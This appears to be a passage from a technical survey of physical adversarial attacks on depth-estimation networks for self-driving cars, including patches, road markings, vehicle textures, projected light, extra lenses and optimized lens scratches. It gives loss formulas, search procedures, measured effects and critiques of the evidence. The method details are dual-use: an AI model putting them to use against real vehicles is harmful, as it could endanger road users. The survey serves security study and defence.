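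Another term in the loss camouflages the patch as rust or dirt using style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the look of another. Cheng and colleagues consider the result more natural than earlier patches, based on a comparison of pictures and on other groups' studies of style transfer. They report no test with viewers of their own.

The next table shows the average change in predicted depth, in meters, for a car 7 meters away in 100 edited KITTI scenes. The three networks are Monodepth2 and two related self-supervised models. Every patch covers one ninth of the car's rear.

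| Patch position | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of nine fixed positions | 3.23 | 1.38 | 1.12 |
| Strongest of nine fixed positions | 14.95 | 7.70 | 5.66 |
| Found by the search | 16.84 | 15.23 | 6.31 |

An outward shift of 16.84 meters makes the car appear about 24 meters away, a relative error of +2.4. Patches on pedestrians caused errors of 10 to 14 meters, and patches on traffic barriers caused errors of 4 to 8 meters. The patch's position also affects the error, and the same fixed position was the most effective for all three networks.

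The object-wide loss strengthened the attack more than the search for a position did. On Monodepth2, a patch at the strongest fixed position caused an error of 8.47 meters when the loss covered only the patch, and 14.95 meters when it covered the whole car. Adding the search raised the error to 16.84 meters. With the patch-only loss, the search lowered the error from 8.47 to 6.38 meters, because that loss contains no information about the rest of the car.

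Cheng and colleagues then put a patch on a real car and filmed it on three driving routes. The average error over about 1,300 frames was 7.77 meters, compared with 0.64 meters in a similar set of drives without the patch, and a 3D object detector working from the depth maps failed to detect the car in most frames. The averages for the three routes ranged from 6.73 to 8.92 meters, so the result does not depend on a single route. The main text does not explain what these errors were measured against. For an edited image, the reference is the network's prediction for the same scene without the patch, but a frame from a real drive has no matching version without the patch.

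### Spreading the error beyond the patch

Even the best of these patches left about a third of the car's pixels less than 10 meters off on Monodepth2. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *APARATE*, tried to move the rest with a loss that treats covered and uncovered pixels differently:

L = L₁² + L₂

L₁ is the distance between the predicted depth and the target depth for pixels under the patch, and L₂ is the same distance for the rest of the object. Guesmi and colleagues measure both on a scale from 0 to 1. When L₁ falls to 0.1, the gradient of L₁² is only 0.2, while the gradient of L₂ is still 1. The optimizer therefore works mainly to bring the predicted depth of the uncovered pixels closer to the target.

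The program also uses an object detector to find the cars or people in the training images and places the patch at the center of each one. This produces a single pattern for a whole class of objects at many distances. The detector is not used once the patch is finished.

The team compared APARATE with versions of the two earlier attacks, using Monodepth2 and patches of the same size and shape. For nearby cars, the average change was 0.55 for APARATE, 0.21 for the method of Cheng and colleagues and 0.13 for that of Yamanaka and colleagues. The patches affected 99%, 47% and 26% of the target area, respectively.

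These values are in normalized disparity, in which 1 is the nearest point in the image and 0 the farthest. Disparity is inversely proportional to distance, but the reported error of more than 14 meters relies on a conversion that treats the two as directly proportional, with 0.5 standing for 50 meters. If the nearest point is 5 meters away and the farthest 100, a value of 0.5 corresponds to 2 / (1/5 + 1/100) ≈ 9.5 meters. The comparison between the attacks is still informative, but the figure in meters is unreliable.

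Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, repeated the comparison in meters. Their own attack replaces L₂ with its exponential. Because eˣ has a steeper slope than x² for every x, the uncovered pixels always influence the optimization more than the covered ones. Without a patch, their test car appeared 6.77 meters away. The patches covered about 11% of the car.

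| Attack on Monodepth2 | Average error in meters |
|---|---|
| Yamanaka and colleagues | 1.45 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7.19 |
| APARATE | 16.68 |
| Zhao and colleagues, loss on covered pixels only | 7.34 |
| Zhao and colleagues, loss on uncovered pixels only | 17.72 |
| Zhao and colleagues, both | 19.18 |

The comparison is not quite fair to the older attacks. For the first row, Zhao and colleagues used Yamanaka and colleagues' published patch, which was made for other networks, so the 1.45 meters reflects how well the patch transfers more than how well the method works. The attack by Cheng and colleagues includes a camouflage term that restricts the pattern, and it reached 16.84 meters in their own tests. The last three rows are better evidence because they compare losses within one program. Most of the error comes from the term for uncovered pixels.

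The varying shapes in the title made little difference when the goal was to make the car appear farther away. The error was 19.18 meters with either a rectangle or a free quadrilateral, and 19.27 with a circle. A rectangle left in its starting position still caused an error of 16.53 meters. Shape mattered more when the goal was to blend the car into the background, where the quadrilateral and the circle caused errors of almost 11.7 meters and the rectangle 9.5. The method can also make a car appear closer, though the predicted distance fell only from 6.77 to 5.05 meters in the example shown. Zhao and colleagues could not make a car appear to move sideways.

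*SAAM* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) deals with appearance rather than spread. Its patch starts as a natural picture, such as a painting, and the search keeps every color value within a fixed distance of the original. The paper gives this limit as 0.3 in one place and 0.03 in another, which are about 77 and 8 gray levels on an 8-bit scale, so the permitted change could be either conspicuous or faint. The structural similarity between the patch and the original picture was 0.91 to 0.93.

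In indoor scenes, a SAAM patch covering 0.7% of the image changed the predicted depth by between 0.41 and 0.57, depending on the network. Guesmi and colleagues describe such values as percentages, but their formula takes the absolute difference on the output scale without dividing by the original depth. A patch of random noise changed the prediction by only 0.01, so covering part of the scene has almost no effect by itself. Both the loss and the "affected region" measure include only the pixels under the patch, so SAAM's reported affected region of 99% is not evidence that the error spreads beyond the patch.

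### Ordinary objects in the wrong place

The most natural-looking attack, *π-Jack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), uses no printed pattern. The attacker places an everyday object, such as a traffic sign, a ladder or a clump of grass, so that the network misjudges the distance of something else. Zheng and colleagues argue that camouflaged patches on the back of a car still look odd, and that an attacker often can't attach anything to the target.

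The attack exploits the perspective cues around the target. A ladder whose straight lines match those of a distant tree can make the tree appear almost as close as the ladder. In one real scene, however, a warning sign hid the base of a tree, and the network placed the tree farther away, next to the trees behind it. This agrees with the evidence that networks judge distance from the point where an object meets the ground.

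The search treats the network as a black box:

- It blanks out parts of the image, fills them in and records how much the target's depth changes, which shows where the network is sensitive.
- It keeps only the places where an object could plausibly and legally stand.
- It renders candidate objects there with realistic light and shadow, and uses a particle swarm (many candidates that move towards the best ones found so far) to look for the position and angle that change the target's depth most.
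- It averages over five consecutive frames and five lighting conditions, so that the effect survives the car's movement.

In edited KITTI scenes, the average error was 14.75 meters. The median error by target was lowest for traffic signs (10.15 meters) and vehicles (11.18 meters) and highest for trees (19.68 meters). The kind of object mattered more than its size. Long, thin objects such as poles and flags caused median errors above 20 meters, whereas bulkier roadblocks caused median errors of about 4 meters. The attack was optimized on Monodepth2, and the errors it caused were only 2 to 3 meters smaller on DepthHints and ManyDepth.

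The way these errors are measured probably makes them look larger than they are. The objective is the absolute change in depth, so errors towards and away from the camera count equally. The targets include distant trees and buildings, for which 15 meters can be a modest relative error, while the patched cars in the other studies were only 7 meters away. The formula also averages over all pixels of the original target, including any that the new object covers, where a smaller predicted depth is correct. The main results include no comparison with the same objects placed at random, so they do not show how much the search contributes.

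### Patches on the road

A patch attached to a car mainly affects the predicted distance of that car. The adversarial road marking (AdvRM) attack in *Beware of Road Markings* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts the patch on the road instead, where it can change the predicted distance of whatever stands just beyond it.

They first looked for the pixels that matter most when a network estimates the depth of a chosen region. They measured each pixel's influence by the gradient of the region's average predicted depth with respect to that pixel, averaged over the three color channels. In eight networks of different designs, the most influential pixels consistently included the road next to the region, even when the region itself was not on the road. The road was less dominant in the maps that Zheng and colleagues made for Monodepth2. The road and a building beside it mattered most for a car, while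 the sidewalk and the trees on the horizon mattered most for a road sign.

Gradients show only where very small changes matter. Moving the patch is a more direct test, which Liu and colleagues ran on Monodepth2 with patches of similar size. The table gives the average increase in the obstacle's predicted depth as a fraction of its original value.

| Obstacle | Patch above it | Patch to its right | Patch on the road |
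|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.27 | 0.21 | 2.43 |
| Car | 0.41 | 0.29 | 1.87 |
| Roadblock | 0.51 | 0.43 | 3.16 |

The road patch had 4 to 11 times the effect of the others. Liu and colleagues explain this by perspective. A lane keeps the same width in reality but narrows in the image, so it provides a scale for everything on it. Another possible explanation is that the patch's upper edge touches the obstacle's lower edge, where the pasted-car experiments found the cue that networks use most. When Liu and colleagues moved obstacles up to 20 pixels away from the patch, the effect shrank on two of the three networks tested, so the contact point may matter more than the road as a whole, at least for some networks.

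During optimization, the program inserts random cars, pedestrians and roadblocks behind the patch so that it works on different obstacles. The loss increases the obstacle's predicted depth and gives double weight to pixels whose predicted depth has changed less than average. Other terms make the patch look like a road marking and keep the predicted depth of the patched road unchanged, since an apparent hole in the road would reveal the attack.

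The average relative increase in predicted distance over all eight networks was 1.507. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle at 12 meters that appears to be at 30, since 12 × 2.507 ≈ 30. The increase ranged from 0.31 to 4.49 across networks, with a median of about 1.02, which would put the obstacle at about 24 meters.

The conversion to meters also assumes that a network's output is proportional to distance. But the networks in the study produce relative depth, and some relative depth maps contain an unknown shift. Suppose a network adds 12 to every value. If an obstacle moves from 12 to 30 meters, the output goes from 24 to 42, a relative increase of 0.75 instead of 1.5. Comparisons of the same network under different conditions, as in the table above, are safer than the average across networks.

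How well the patch works depends on the obstacle. Liu and colleagues made patches with one type of obstacle and tested them on the others. On Monodepth2, a patch made with pedestrians increased the predicted depth of pedestrians by 3.17 and of cars by 1.31. On GLPN, a transformer-based network, a patch made with pedestrians worked on pedestrians (1.19) but had almost no effect on cars (0.06) or roadblocks (−0.01). Patches made for one network had practically no effect on others, even with three techniques meant to improve transfer, so the attacker needs the target network's weights.

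AdvRM increased the predicted depth of a single car by 1.87, compared with 1.02 for the attack by Cheng and colleagues, and that of three pedestrians by 2.42, compared with 0.14. The difference is large for pedestrians because a patch on one of them has little effect on the other two. But AdvRM's patch is also far bigger. It fills the width of a lane and is about 4.5 meters long, which makes it roughly 16 square meters, while a patch covering one ninth of the rear of a large car is about 0.4 square meters. The difference is smaller in the image because the camera sees the road at a shallow angle. On the three networks used to test patch size, shortening the road patch from 70 to 40 pixels lowered the increase in predicted depth to about 0.25.

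### Edited photographs and real recordings

Although all of these studies describe physical attacks, most of their measurements come from digitally edited photographs. Editing lets researchers compare the same scene with and without the patch, but it leaves out printing errors, reflections, lens blur and the camera's own processing.

| Attack | Edited images | Real recordings | Conditions of the real recordings |
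|---|---|---|---|
| Yamanaka and colleagues | Depth maps only | Depth maps only | Printed patches, upright or tilted |
| Cheng and colleagues | 6.3 to 16.8 m | 7.8 m | Filmed while driving on three routes |
| APARATE | 0.53 to 0.55 of the disparity range | – | – |
| SAAM | 0.4 to 0.6 on the output scale | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19.2 m | Over 7 m | Car placed 7 m from the camera |
| π-Jack | 14.8 m | 10.1 m | 200 scenes at test sites and closed roads |
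| AdvRM, average of eight networks | +151% | – | – |
| AdvRM, cars on Monodepth2 | +187% | +109% | Toy car on a printed road |

The range for APARATE refers to nearby cars. In studies that measured both settings, the effect was generally smaller in reality, by about 30% for π-Jack, 40% for AdvRM, and possibly more for the patches by Zhao and colleagues. The drives by Cheng and colleagues can't be compared this way because the distance to the car varied.

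The physical test of AdvRM is the least realistic of those with measured errors. The car, lane and patch were models at a scale of about 1:50, and the distances spanned 6 centimeters, equivalent to 3 meters on a real road. Nobody in these studies drove over a full-size marking. Wear, wet asphalt and the very shallow viewing angle could make such a patch less effective, although in simulation it still worked when leaves or plastic bags covered parts of it.

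Most attacks weaken with distance. In edited images, the patch by Cheng and colleagues caused errors of more than 3 meters at all distances from 7 to 35 meters, with larger errors at close range. At 7 meters, the car's apparent distance more than triples, but a 3-meter error at 35 meters is less than 10% of the true distance. Randomly varying size, rotation and lighting during optimization increased the error by about 41%. The error caused by π-Jack stayed near 20 meters when the placed object was 5 to 20 meters from the camera, but the median error fell to about 3 meters at 40 meters. The object's direction from the camera also matters, though the median error stayed above 10 meters within 3 degrees of the best direction, or about a meter to either side at 20 meters.

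There is less evidence on lighting. Cheng and colleagues drove through shadows and in light from different directions, but did not report errors for each condition. Zhao and colleagues say that strong light washes out the printed pattern and that rain, snow and poor visibility greatly reduce its effect. Zheng and colleagues found little change between 100 and 1,000 lux, but 1,000 lux is only about as bright as an overcast day, and direct sunlight can be a hundred times brighter. An attack that uses an ordinary object does not depend on exact colors, so glare should weaken it less than one that uses a printed pattern.

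Viewing angle is the largest gap in the testing of patches on vehicles. The tests mostly show the rear of a car from almost directly behind, with sideways offsets of at most a meter in the edited images of Cheng and colleagues. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) criticizes flat patches for affecting only a small area and failing from other viewpoints. The first criticism no longer holds for patches optimized with an object-wide loss, which can change the predicted distance of nearly the whole car. The second is hard to dismiss because a patch on the rear can't be seen from the side.

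## Do whole-vehicle textures, projected light and damaged lenses mislead depth networks?

A flat patch on the back of a car looks narrower as the camera moves to the side, and at 60 degrees from directly behind, it looks half as wide. A texture that covers the whole vehicle avoids this problem because part of it always faces the camera, but it is harder to design because the pattern has to work on curved surfaces and from every direction.

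### A repeating texture for any vehicle

*Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* introduced the first such texture for depth networks, called 3D2Fool. In 3D graphics, each car model has its own map from a flat image to the points on its body, so a texture made for one car doesn't fit another. 3D2Fool gets around this by optimizing a small square pattern that should work wherever it lands. At each step, the program

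- flips or rotates the square at random, repeats it like wallpaper and cuts out a random piece
- wraps the piece around a 3D car and renders the car from a random direction, 3 to 15 meters away
- adds glare, shadow, rain or fog and pastes the car into a street scene from CARLA, a driving simulator
- runs the depth network and adjusts the square to make the whole car look farther away.

The main loss is the average squared inverse depth over the car's pixels, as in the flat-patch attack by Cheng and colleagues. Two other terms keep the pattern smooth and its colors close to ten printable ones.

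The table gives the average error in meters for simulated vehicles seen from all sides.

| Texture on the vehicle | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth | RobustDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Random colors | 3.07 | 2.83 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| APARATE's pattern | 6.88 | 6.05 | 3.13 | 0.95 |
| 3D2Fool | 12.75 | 10.31 | 6.78 | 2.24 |

RobustDepth, which was trained on images with simulated bad weather, was by far the hardest to mislead. Zheng, Lin and colleagues define the error as the difference from the prediction for an ordinary vehicle, so the first row should be zero, but it isn't. A small part of the other figures may therefore not come from the texture.

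The comparison with APARATE and other patch attacks is also limited, because the team retrained the patches and spread them over the whole vehicle, where they bend and stretch in ways their designers didn't plan for. It shows that the older patterns work poorly when they cover a vehicle, but not that they are weaker than the new method on the flat rear of a car. A better test is to remove parts of the new method. On Monodepth2, the error was 7.67 meters with neither the wallpaper step nor the simulated weather, 8.15 with only the weather, and 11.06 with only the wallpaper step.

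The error depends strongly on the viewing angle. It exceeded 20 meters between 60 and 120 degrees and between 230 and 300 degrees, presumably the car's two sides. Those ranges cover about 36% of a full circle, so if the test views were evenly spread, the overall average of 12.75 meters implies an average error below 9 meters across all other directions, including the view of a driver following the car. Most of the tested textures worked well at distances up to about 9 meters and less well beyond that.

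The same square also worked on buses (15.07 meters), trucks (14.11) and pedestrians (8.37). Its effect was 3.9% smaller in sunshine and 3.4% smaller in rain than in cloudy weather. The effect was larger in fog, but Monodepth2 does worse in fog even without an attack. On Monodepth2, only half of the vehicle's pixels were off by 10 meters or more on average, so the claim that vehicles vanish from the depth map is too strong for the average case.

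For the physical test, the team covered 1:24 scale model cars with the printed texture and took 300 photographs with a phone. The average error was 10.2 meters outdoors and 10.7 indoors. These errors are in Monodepth2's distance estimates for photographs of toy cars, and nobody has measured the effect on a full-sized vehicle. *R-PGA* (2026), which studies camouflage against vehicle detectors, gives reasons to expect a weaker effect. Simulators differ from real streets, and most attacks simplify the lighting and ignore how the material reflects light. They also optimize the average result, so the texture can fail after a small change in conditions.

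Whole-vehicle textures can also be used to attack systems with two cameras. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) optimizes textures against stereo depth estimation, either to blend a vehicle into the background or to make it appear closer.

### One texture against detection and depth

Driving systems often detect objects and estimate depth from the same image. Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025), in *BiTAA*, searched for a single change to a car that disrupts both tasks. They represented the car as a cloud of 3D Gaussians, which are small, soft-edged ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid has 14 adjustable numbers: three for position, one for opacity, three for size, four for rotation and three for color. A program can render the cloud from any direction and calculate how each number affects the image, so gradient descent can find a change that works from several views.

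The attack combines two main losses:

detection loss = −log(1 − p)

depth loss = (log d − log d₀ − sβ)²

Here p is the detector's highest confidence that it sees a vehicle, and d and d₀ are the predicted depths with and without the attack. The attacker sets s to +1 to make the car appear farther away or −1 to make it appear closer, and β sets the size of the shift. This attack aims for a chosen error, while most depth attacks aim for the largest possible one. With s = +1 and β = 0.10, a car at 20 meters should appear at 20 × e^0.10 ≈ 22.1 meters. The measured shifts in log depth were +0.102 and −0.108, close to the targets of ±0.10. The experiments did not go beyond β = 0.10, so they show fine control only over small shifts.

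The attack lowered the detectors' mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 74.7% to 15.0%, but raised the average relative depth error only from 0.188 to 0.199. The depth measure ignores whether an estimate is too near or too far, so making a car seem farther away can even reduce the error if the network had placed it too close. 3D2Fool also raised the depth error only slightly, to 0.195 in the same test.

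Zhang and colleagues also optimized the texture for one task and tested it on the other. Textures made only against detectors raised the depth error by an average of 17.1%, while textures made only against depth networks lowered detection accuracy by 5.6%. They conclude that attacks transfer more strongly from detection to depth. But the two percentages aren't on the same scale, because one is a relative rise in an error and the other a relative fall in a score. The 17.1% is also hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where the combined attack raised the depth error by only about 6% and five earlier attacks on detectors barely changed it.

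The optimization may alter a car's shape as well as its colors, although a penalty discourages this. A printed wrap can change only the colors. The team tested one on a 1:30 model car, photographed from about 17 centimeters to imitate a distance of 5 meters. The detector classified the model as an umbrella, a bicycle or a sink, and the depth maps changed over the car body. The paper includes pictures of these depth maps but no error measurements for them.

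### Generated objects near the target

An attacker who can't cover the target can put something next to it, as π-Jack does with everyday objects. In *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate the object's appearance. They first test which parts of the scene most influence the target's predicted depth. A vision-language model then suggests an object that would look normal there, and a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, paints it into the image.

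At each step, the program computes the gradient δ that would bring the target's predicted depth closer to twice its original value. Adding δ directly tends to produce visible noise. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply it by J, the matrix of derivatives of the diffusion model's own output. This strengthens changes that the model treats as part of a coherent picture and weakens the rest. Computing J in full would be expensive, but the product needs only a second run of the model:

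Jδ ≈ s(z) − s(z − δ)

where z is the unfinished picture and s the output of the diffusion model.

The next table shows the average increase in the target's predicted depth, as a fraction of its original value, across 459 KITTI scenes. AdvRM is the patch disguised as a road marking.

| Attack | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth | MonoDEVSNet | Depth Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRM | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
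| One object | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Two objects | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Four objects | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

With four objects, the average increase is 0.46, which would make a target at 20 meters appear at 29. A single object is weaker than AdvRM on three of the five networks, so much of the advantage comes from using several. In AdvRM's own tests, the increase for cars on Monodepth2 was 1.87, six times as much as here. Those tests used obstacles inserted on straight roads, while Chen and colleagues used the original traffic, including parked cars and pedestrians at the roadside. Results for a road patch evidently depend heavily on the choice of scenes.

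The study includes two controls that π-Jack lacked. Four optimized objects at random positions increased the depth on Monodepth2 by only 0.12, and four ordinary generated objects at the most influential positions decreased it by 0.04. Both the position and the optimized appearance are therefore necessary, and the presence of an extra object explains almost none of the effect.

For the real-world test, the team printed the generated objects and placed one at a time near a target. A traffic cone increased a pedestrian's predicted distance by 42%, a manhole cover increased a cyclist's by 18% and a pile of leaves increased a vehicle's by 11%. These effects were 14% to 24% weaker than those in edited images of the same scenes. A flat print of a cone will look wrong from the side, and the paper reports no results by viewing angle.

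### Patterns of light, tuned in the real scene

A projector can change an object's appearance without anyone touching it. The pattern passes through the projector, mixes with the room light, reflects off the object and goes through the camera before it reaches the depth network. An attacker can't compute a gradient through this chain. Daimo and Ono (2023) simulated the chain instead, but their patterns worked less well in reality than in simulation.

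*Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* tests patterns in the real scene instead of a simulation. In each round, a projector displays about 30 candidate patterns in turn, a camera photographs each one, and the network estimates depth from the photograph. The attack aims to make the network output the depth map of the same scene without the object, so it scores each pattern by the total difference between the estimated depth map and that target. An evolution strategy then generates new candidates around the best ones. In one experiment, 800 rounds of 31 patterns required 24,800 photographs.

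To measure how much of an object remains in the depth map, the team averaged the ratio

e = |d − d_back| / |d_orig − d_back|

over the lit pixels. Here d is the predicted depth under the light, d_orig the prediction without it and d_back the depth of the background. A value of 1 means that the object is fully present and 0 that it has disappeared. On Depth Anything V2, the attack reduced e to 0.312 for a locker, and all but the locker's edges appeared to be at the wall behind it. On an older indoor network, a sofa disappeared except for an armrest that the projector did not light, and half of a gas stove disappeared.

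The team also optimized a pattern in simulation, where it made half of the locker disappear. The pattern had a much weaker effect when projected onto the real object, but tuning it in the scene closed most of this gap.

This attack has severe limitations. The scene was a 1/12-scale room with a fixed camera, and the attacker needs the network's depth map for every photograph. The projected light is clearly visible. A projector can only add light, so it can't darken a bright surface, and strong daylight would probably wash the pattern out, as it did with the infrared lights used against optical flow. The paper does not test whether a pattern still works after the camera or object moves.

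### A lens in front of the camera

All of these attacks change the scene, but an attacker with brief access to the camera can instead change how it records every scene. In *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) put an extra lens in front of the camera, extending their earlier *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024). A concave lens makes objects look smaller, which should make them seem farther away, and a convex lens close to the camera should have the opposite effect. The attacker doesn't need any knowledge of the network.

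A lens that covers the camera's whole view can mislead a depth network because it changes a car's size in the image and its distance below the horizon by the same factor, so both cues indicate the same false distance. The change in position matters because Van Dijk and de Croon found that depth networks ignore an object's size if it stays at the same position in the image. A lens that covers only part of the view leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

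The simulations by Zhou and colleagues fit this explanation. The table compares Monodepth2's predictions with the distance expected from size alone (the original prediction divided by the magnification).

| Change to the image | Original prediction | Implied by size | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image enlarged 1.25 times | 21.1 m | 16.9 m | 16.4 m |
| Whole image enlarged 1.67 times | 21.1 m | 12.6 m | 14.0 m |
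| Circle around the car enlarged 2 times | 24.7 m | 12.3 m | 17.3 m |
| Circle around the car enlarged 3 times | 24.7 m | 8.2 m | 11.4 m |
| Circle around the car shrunk to 0.8 | 14.0 m | 17.5 m | 14.3 m |
| Circle around the car shrunk to 0.6 | 14.0 m | 23.3 m | 14.8 m |

The prediction roughly follows the geometry when the whole image changes, but the predicted distance hardly changes when only a circle around the car shrinks, which might cause a vehicle to brake too late.

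The physical tests used real lenses on a test car's camera and on a phone, with a vehicle 6, 9 or 12 meters away. The paper reports an average error rate of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. These rates measure how far the predictions were from the distance given by the optics formula, not the size of the effect, so a lower rate means a more accurate attack. A weak lens can score well even if it doesn't change the prediction, because its expected distance is almost the true one. Without any lens, the predictions were off by about 8% on average.

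With a concave lens on the test car's camera, the vehicle appeared farther away than without a lens in 16 of 27 measurements. The largest increase was from 8.6 to 10.9 meters. At 6 meters, the lens usually made the vehicle look closer, the opposite of the intended effect. Results with the phone were more consistent, and the largest increase was from 12.7 to 16.7 meters. Convex lenses often blurred the vehicle, sometimes so badly that an object detector missed it, and the 29.84% figure excludes those cases.

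The team also simulated a car crashing into a fire truck. They edited the simulator's true depth map at the position of the lens and did not run a depth network on the altered image. The false depth caused the crash, but the simulation is not evidence that a lens would produce that depth. The attack is also easy to notice, and the team suggests detecting it by the blur or by comparing the camera's data with other sensors' data.

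### A scratch that needs a bright light

A scratch is harder to recognize as an attack than an extra lens. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, a paper for the 2027 security conference NDSS, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied SLASH, an attack that uses small scratches on a camera's lens or protective cover. The scratch is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it is hard to see in an ordinary image. When light from a headlight or a bright reflection hits it, the scratch scatters some of that light across the image in a long streak that looks like ordinary lens flare.

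The attacker chooses the scratch but not the streak, whose position also depends on the light. In the model by He and colleagues, the streak lies along the scratch's projection onto the image, centered on the point nearest to the light source:

c = q + ((r − q) · u) u

Here r is the position of the light in the image, q is any point on the projected scratch, and u is a unit vector along the scratch. If the scratch projects to a vertical line at column 800 and a headlight is at column 760 and row 500, the streak is centered at column 800 and row 500. The streak moves with the headlight and weakens as the headlight gets farther from the line.

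The attacker optimizes only four numbers, an angle and an offset for each of two straight scratches. An evolution strategy tries 100 combinations on a depth network and keeps the one that decreases or increases a chosen vehicle's predicted depth on average over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames. The search uses the network's output but not its gradients.

He and colleagues rendered the streaks into 892 frames from nuScenes, a driving dataset with laser-measured distances. The table gives the results as percentages of the true distance. The first column of numbers shows the network's error without an attack, and the next three show how much the scratches change it. The last two columns, from a separate test, show how much of the effect remained in scenes and on vehicles that the search had not used, at similar distances and angles.

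| Network | Error without attack | Random scratches | Optimized: closer | Optimized: farther | Kept: closer | Kept: farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, day | +9.6 | −3.0 | −20.3 | +14.3 | 62% | 46% |
| Monodepth2, night | −11.2 | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 | 87% | 32% |
| md4all, day | +6.6 | −1.1 | −15.7 | +11.5 | 24% | 52% |
| md4all, night | +13.9 | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 | 43% | 90% |
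| DCPI-Depth, day | −0.4 | −0.6 | −9.3 | +5.0 | 69% | 69% |
| DCPI-Depth, night | +2.9 | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 | 92% | 63% |

The often-quoted "32% closer" and "36% farther" are shifts from the network's prediction without an attack. At night, md4all estimates the distance to a vehicle 20 meters away as about 22.8 meters without an attack and 16.3 meters with one, which is about 19% too close. DCPI-Depth's estimate moves from 20.6 to 27.8 meters, which is 39% too far.

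Random scratches had less effect than optimized ones in every row, so ordinary wear should be less harmful than a deliberate attack. The difference is small for Monodepth2 at night, where random scratches shifted the prediction by −7.8 and scratches optimized to shift it the other way moved it by +8.5. The random figure is also an average of positive and negative shifts, which partly cancel, so some accidental scratches may shift the prediction considerably more than the average.

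The attack kept 24% to 92% of its effect on unseen scenes. A high share can still mean a small shift, as with the 92%, where the shift was 6.3% instead of 6.9%. The 90% for md4all is more worrying because the vehicle still appeared 28% farther away.

Monocular 3D detectors, which output a box for each object, were much harder to mislead. Across three detectors, the attack shifted the estimated distance by at most 8.5%, and random scratches shifted it by at most 1.3%. He et al. suggest that detectors benefit from having learned the typical size of a car. During the day, the detectors also missed 6% to 8% of the vehicles they had found without the attack. At night they missed fewer than 1%, although the search was designed to avoid scratches that made a vehicle disappear.

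Scratches optimized for one network also affected others, but the attacker had less control over the effect. Whichever network they were optimized for, the scratches moved DCPI-Depth's predictions farther away and mostly moved Monodepth2's and md4all's closer. When the team tested scratches optimized for depth networks on the detectors at night, the distances changed by less than 2%, but 13% to 52% of the vehicles disappeared. An attacker who doesn't know the target network may therefore still cause failures, but can't choose which ones.

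#### Tests with real covers

For the physical tests, the team mounted two synchronized cameras one above the other, with a scratched cover on one and a clean cover on the other. They used acrylic and glass covers, with scratches optimized on nuScenes. They took the clean camera's prediction as the reference because they had no laser measurements.

The shift in a 3D detector's distance estimate for a parked SUV depended on the angle of the light, reaching −10.7% by day and +16.9% at night. When the headlights pointed straight at the cameras, the detector missed the vehicle in every frame from the scratched camera, compared with 6.1% of frames from the clean one. With high beams, glare alone made it miss the vehicle in every frame from the clean camera too.

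In a second test, the SUV drove towards the cameras. The scratches had the most effect between 15 and 30 meters. In the strongest daytime case, md4all's depth prediction rose from about 20 to 26 meters. Acrylic and glass gave similar curves.

Two controls support the result. With clean covers on both cameras, their predictions differed by at most 1.5% by day and by 3.3% to 5.7% at night. With the scratched cover on and the vehicle's lights off at night, the average shift was 0.1% for md4all and −1.6% for the detector. The streak is therefore the likely cause, since the scratch alone has almost no effect. This is stronger physical evidence than the toy cars, although it comes from one vehicle at one site. The tests did not include cameras behind a windshield, and the attack fails when many other lights also produce streaks.

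A second lens did not prevent the error in a brief test with a commercial stereo camera. With a scratched cover over one lens, the camera measured a surface as about 2 meters away when it was actually 21 meters away.

#### Countermeasures

He and colleagues tested three kinds of countermeasure on md4all. Two programs that remove lens flare cut the shift by more than half during the day. At night, they lowered the farther shift only from 23.0% to 21.5% with one program and 19.6% with the other. One of them also erased real headlights. The faster program increased processing time from about 15 to 50 milliseconds per frame, and the slower one increased it to 170.

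General image enhancement was no more reliable. With four methods, the attack still shifted predicted depth 15.9% to 22.6% farther at night. The best of the four changed the prediction by 7.8% even without an attack, and a contrast filter increased the shift toward closer depths from 32.4% to 37.8%.

The third countermeasure was to train md4all further on images with simulated scratches. The team then ran an adaptive attack, optimizing new scratches against the retrained network. At night, the closer shift rose from 32.4% to 33.5%, and the farther shift fell from 23.0% to 20.2%. The network's error without an attack rose from 13.9% to 19.8%. However, the training used random scratches, which had done much less damage than optimized ones. Training on the most harmful scratches might work better. The paper does not report how the retrained network performs against the original scratches.

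## Are self-supervised, supervised and foundation depth models equally vulnerable?

Researchers with access to a depth model's weights have misled models of all three kinds, and no training method clearly protects against attack. The ranking of individual models also changes with the conditions. In tests with scratched lenses, He and colleagues found that DCPI-Depth was the least affected of three networks by day, but at night its predictions moved farther away than those of the other two.

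Comparing depth errors across papers can't show whether the three types of model are equally vulnerable, because the papers use different attacks, images and error measures. The useful evidence comes from studies that apply the same attack to several models. Even these studies rarely show why some models are more vulnerable than others, since the models also differ in architecture, training data and type of output.

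### Metric and relative output

Wong and colleagues attacked the version of Monodepth2 trained on stereo pairs rather than the one trained on video because rescaling a whole scene causes a measurable error only in a model that predicts metric depth.

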